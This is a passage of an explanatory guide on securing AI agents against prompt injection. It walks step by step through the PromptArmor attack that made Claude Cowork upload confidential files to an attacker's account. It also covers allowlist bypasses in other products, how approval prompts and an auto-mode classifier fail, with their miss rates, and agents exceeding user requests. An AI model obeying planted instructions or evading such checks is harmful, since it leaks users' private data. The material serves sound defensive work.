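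The list fails if the attacker can collect data from a permitted site. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The attack went like this:

1. The user connects a folder of confidential files and adds a document found online. The document contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
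2. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the document's help.
3. The model follows the hidden instructions and runs a command that uploads a file to Anthropic's storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy lets the upload through, because Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic.
5. The file arrives in the attacker's account.

Cowork did not ask for approval at any point. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a separate test. Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat app before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but had not fixed the flaw.

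Anthropic concluded that permitting an address also permits everything that anyone can do there. To fix this, it added a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the current Cowork session's token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. This proxy has to run alongside the agent's code because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

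That fix works because each Cowork session has only one legitimate account. Other lists of permitted sites have failed in ways that are harder to repair. Google's coding tool Antigravity permitted a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Superhuman AI accepted images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a web address. A Salesforce list still included a domain the company had let expire, and researchers registered it and received the stolen data. In EchoLeak, a permitted Microsoft service passed the data on.

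A developer therefore has to check whether strangers can store data on each permitted site, whether the site will forward a request, and whether the same owner still controls it. The developer also has to check which tools the list covers. Cowork's network limits, for example, don't apply to its web search and page-fetching tools, or to anything the user connects through the Model Context Protocol.

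### Handling the model's output

A program that uses a language model should treat the model's output as untrusted, because a stranger may have influenced it. The right precaution depends on what the program will do with the output.

| Output | Safe handling | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An image in a reply | Don't load it automatically | Put false information in the text |
| A link | Show the full address and wait for the user | Persuade the user to open it |
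| A sum | Accept only numbers and arithmetic symbols | Cause a wrong answer |
| A longer program | Run it in a sandbox without credentials or network access | Cause a wrong result or damage files in the sandbox |
| A value for a database query | Use a parameterised query | Choose the wrong record |
| A whole database query | Limit what the database connection may read and change | Do anything within those limits |

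Blocking images is a minor inconvenience in an email assistant but a larger one in a product that has to show charts or photographs. The developer can store those images on the company's own servers and allow loading only from there. However, if the server can fetch an image from any address the model supplies, data can still leak through the server's requests.

A parameterised query doesn't check whether the user may see the result, so the database has to check the user's permission separately. Without that check, if planted text changes a customer number, the query will return another customer's record.

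### What people approve

An approval prompt pauses the agent and leaves the decision to its user. It can prevent almost any harmful action, but only if the user understands what will happen. OpenAI recommends showing what the action will change and where any data will go. For example, "Allow email?" is much less informative than "Send your October calendar to an address you have never written to?" Many users can't judge a long shell command at all when an agent proposes one.

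Claude Code, like the Manus agent, has sometimes prompted the user for approval too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers told Anthropic about three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a startup command from a downloaded project's settings file before showing the trust prompt. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such settings only after the user has answered.

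People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they are paying attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

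Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own data at risk and may have been less careful than they would be at work, so ordinary users could refuse more often.

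One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay inside it don't need approval. A user who would have seen 50 prompts sees about eight and has a better chance of reading them.

### Approval by a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks on an earlier version:

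- A detector scans what tools return. If it finds a likely planted instruction, it adds a warning to the context window.
- A classifier reviews risky actions before they run. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and it reasons at length only about actions that the quick check would block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the retrieved text or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in retrieved text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a misled agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But without this context, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as whether the number in a call to delete "job 17" came from a reliable search or a guess.

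Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4%. Its rate of missed dangers varied more.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Real cases in which the agent went beyond the user's request (52 cases, earlier version) | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send out private data (1,000 cases, earlier version) | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
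| Synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |

The first figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The Apollo result includes some attacks that Anthropic had already seen, although the classifier's performance also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld.

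Auto mode did far better than the paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more. A careful expert might add more than these testers did, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't clearly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users mostly chose their own mode, and may have chosen auto mode for different kinds of work.

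Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, and the test shows little about how much auto mode added. It shows more about Codex's automatic reviewer, which reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer. The attacks were also a fixed set, developed against an older Claude model and not revised against either reviewer.

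In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which steals data, before testing. Installing software before a test is normal, so neither the user's request nor the command would look suspicious.

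A classifier that relies on the user's wishes also can't help much if the attacker deceives the user. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. This was direct injection, since the user supplied the text. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped it.

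### The Rule of Two

Developers also need a way to decide when an agent can work without supervision. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta and partly on a rule for programmers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Under Chromium's rule, the browser's code should combine no more than two of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

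An email assistant normally has all three of Meta's properties. Its developer could remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could instead restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Each of these changes stops a stranger's email from leading to data theft. Limiting mail to trusted senders is still a weak protection, because a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

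An agent can change its combination during a session, but the order matters. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web, then switches to private company systems with communication turned off. It can't turn communication back on, because text from the web may still be in the context window along with the private data.

The lethal trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property also covers actions such as deleting a file. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*, but objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (being able to change things) as safe. An agent with both properties may do harm without access to private data. For example, a planted instruction could make it post spam on a public forum. Willison repeated the objection on Hacker News as simonw (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*.

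Some of this disagreement is about how to interpret B. Meta could reply that a company's only copy of a public website is a sensitive system, so an agent that can delete it has all three properties. But if every system that an attacker could damage counts as sensitive, almost any useful agent with A and C also has B, and the rule permits much less than it seems to. Anthropic's advice for Cowork avoids this problem with a simpler test, under which it is dangerous for an agent to both read outside content and be able to take harmful actions, whether or not private data is involved.

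Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example by misinforming its user. The rule accepts human approval as a safeguard for agents with all three properties, but this depends on someone reading the approval request.

### One assistant with all the limits

Suppose Ana's assistant can read her email and calendar, send mail, use a web browser and run small programs. Its developer could restrict it as follows.

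| Limit | What Ana loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| It can read mail and add appointments, but can't delete anything | Automatic tidying of her inbox | Add a false appointment |
| It can email only her contacts, after she has approved the full message | Replies while she is away | Get a harmful message past her if she doesn't read it closely |
| It browses without her logins, in a session that contains no mail | Bookings through her accounts, and searches based on her mail | Give it false information on a web page |
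| Its replies contain no images or clickable links | Pictures and quick access to pages | Persuade her to type in an address |
| Its programs run without credentials or network access | Tasks that need newly downloaded software | Cause a wrong result |

Suppose Ana wants a hotel for a conference, and the dates are in an organiser's email. Without the limits, she could make one request and the assistant would read the email, search for hotels, compare them and book one with her saved card. But an instruction planted in the email or on a hotel's website could give an attacker access to her whole inbox and her money.

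With the limits, the assistant reads the email and gives Ana the town and dates. She types these into a new browsing session, the assistant suggests three hotels, and she makes the booking herself. The organiser's email could still contain the wrong town, and text on a hotel's website could lead the assistant to recommend a bad room. But the website can't obtain Ana's mail, because none of it is in that session. She would lose this protection if she pasted the whole email into the new session.

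These limits don't prevent a false summary or make the assistant answer a question it has refused. They don't cap the assistant's costs either, so the developer also needs a budget for each task. The loss of convenience would probably be acceptable to someone who books one hotel a year. It would be harder to accept in an assistant that arranges travel for hundreds of employees, and its developer might do better to build a booking tool that accepts only a town, dates and a price limit.

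### Controls in products and advice for operators

ChatGPT users can also give up some functions for greater safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off tools an attacker could use to send data out. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and by June was making it available to personal accounts, including free ones. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an attacker's server. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that users also lose Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and web images in ordinary replies.

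According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. Data may also still get out. OpenAI names connected apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Willison approves of the design because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

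Cowork's users can approve actions themselves, use the automatic check, or skip approvals. In every mode, Cowork asks before it permanently deletes files. The protection is weaker when Claude operates the user's screen, because no sandbox separates it from the apps there. Claude must ask before it uses each app, but a link it clicks can open another app without permission. Anthropic advises against scheduling unattended tasks that involve sensitive files, purchases or messages.

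Official bodies have also begun to address agents. Anthropic refers operators to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards agency, and to guidance from six agencies on adopting agents. Australia's cybersecurity centre led that guidance, and CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contributed. OpenAI cites an agent standards initiative by NIST and CAISI. David C's advice to enforce limits in ordinary code also came from the NCSC.

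OpenAI advises companies to keep a list of their agents, with a responsible person for each and a record of what it can reach. It also recommends logging who requested each action, where any data went and what changed, and practising how to stop an agent and revoke its access. However, Anthropic warns that if planted text misleads an agent into stealing data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. To connect that request to an attack, investigators would also need to know what the agent had read beforehand, but storing all of that text would give the company another collection of private data to protect.
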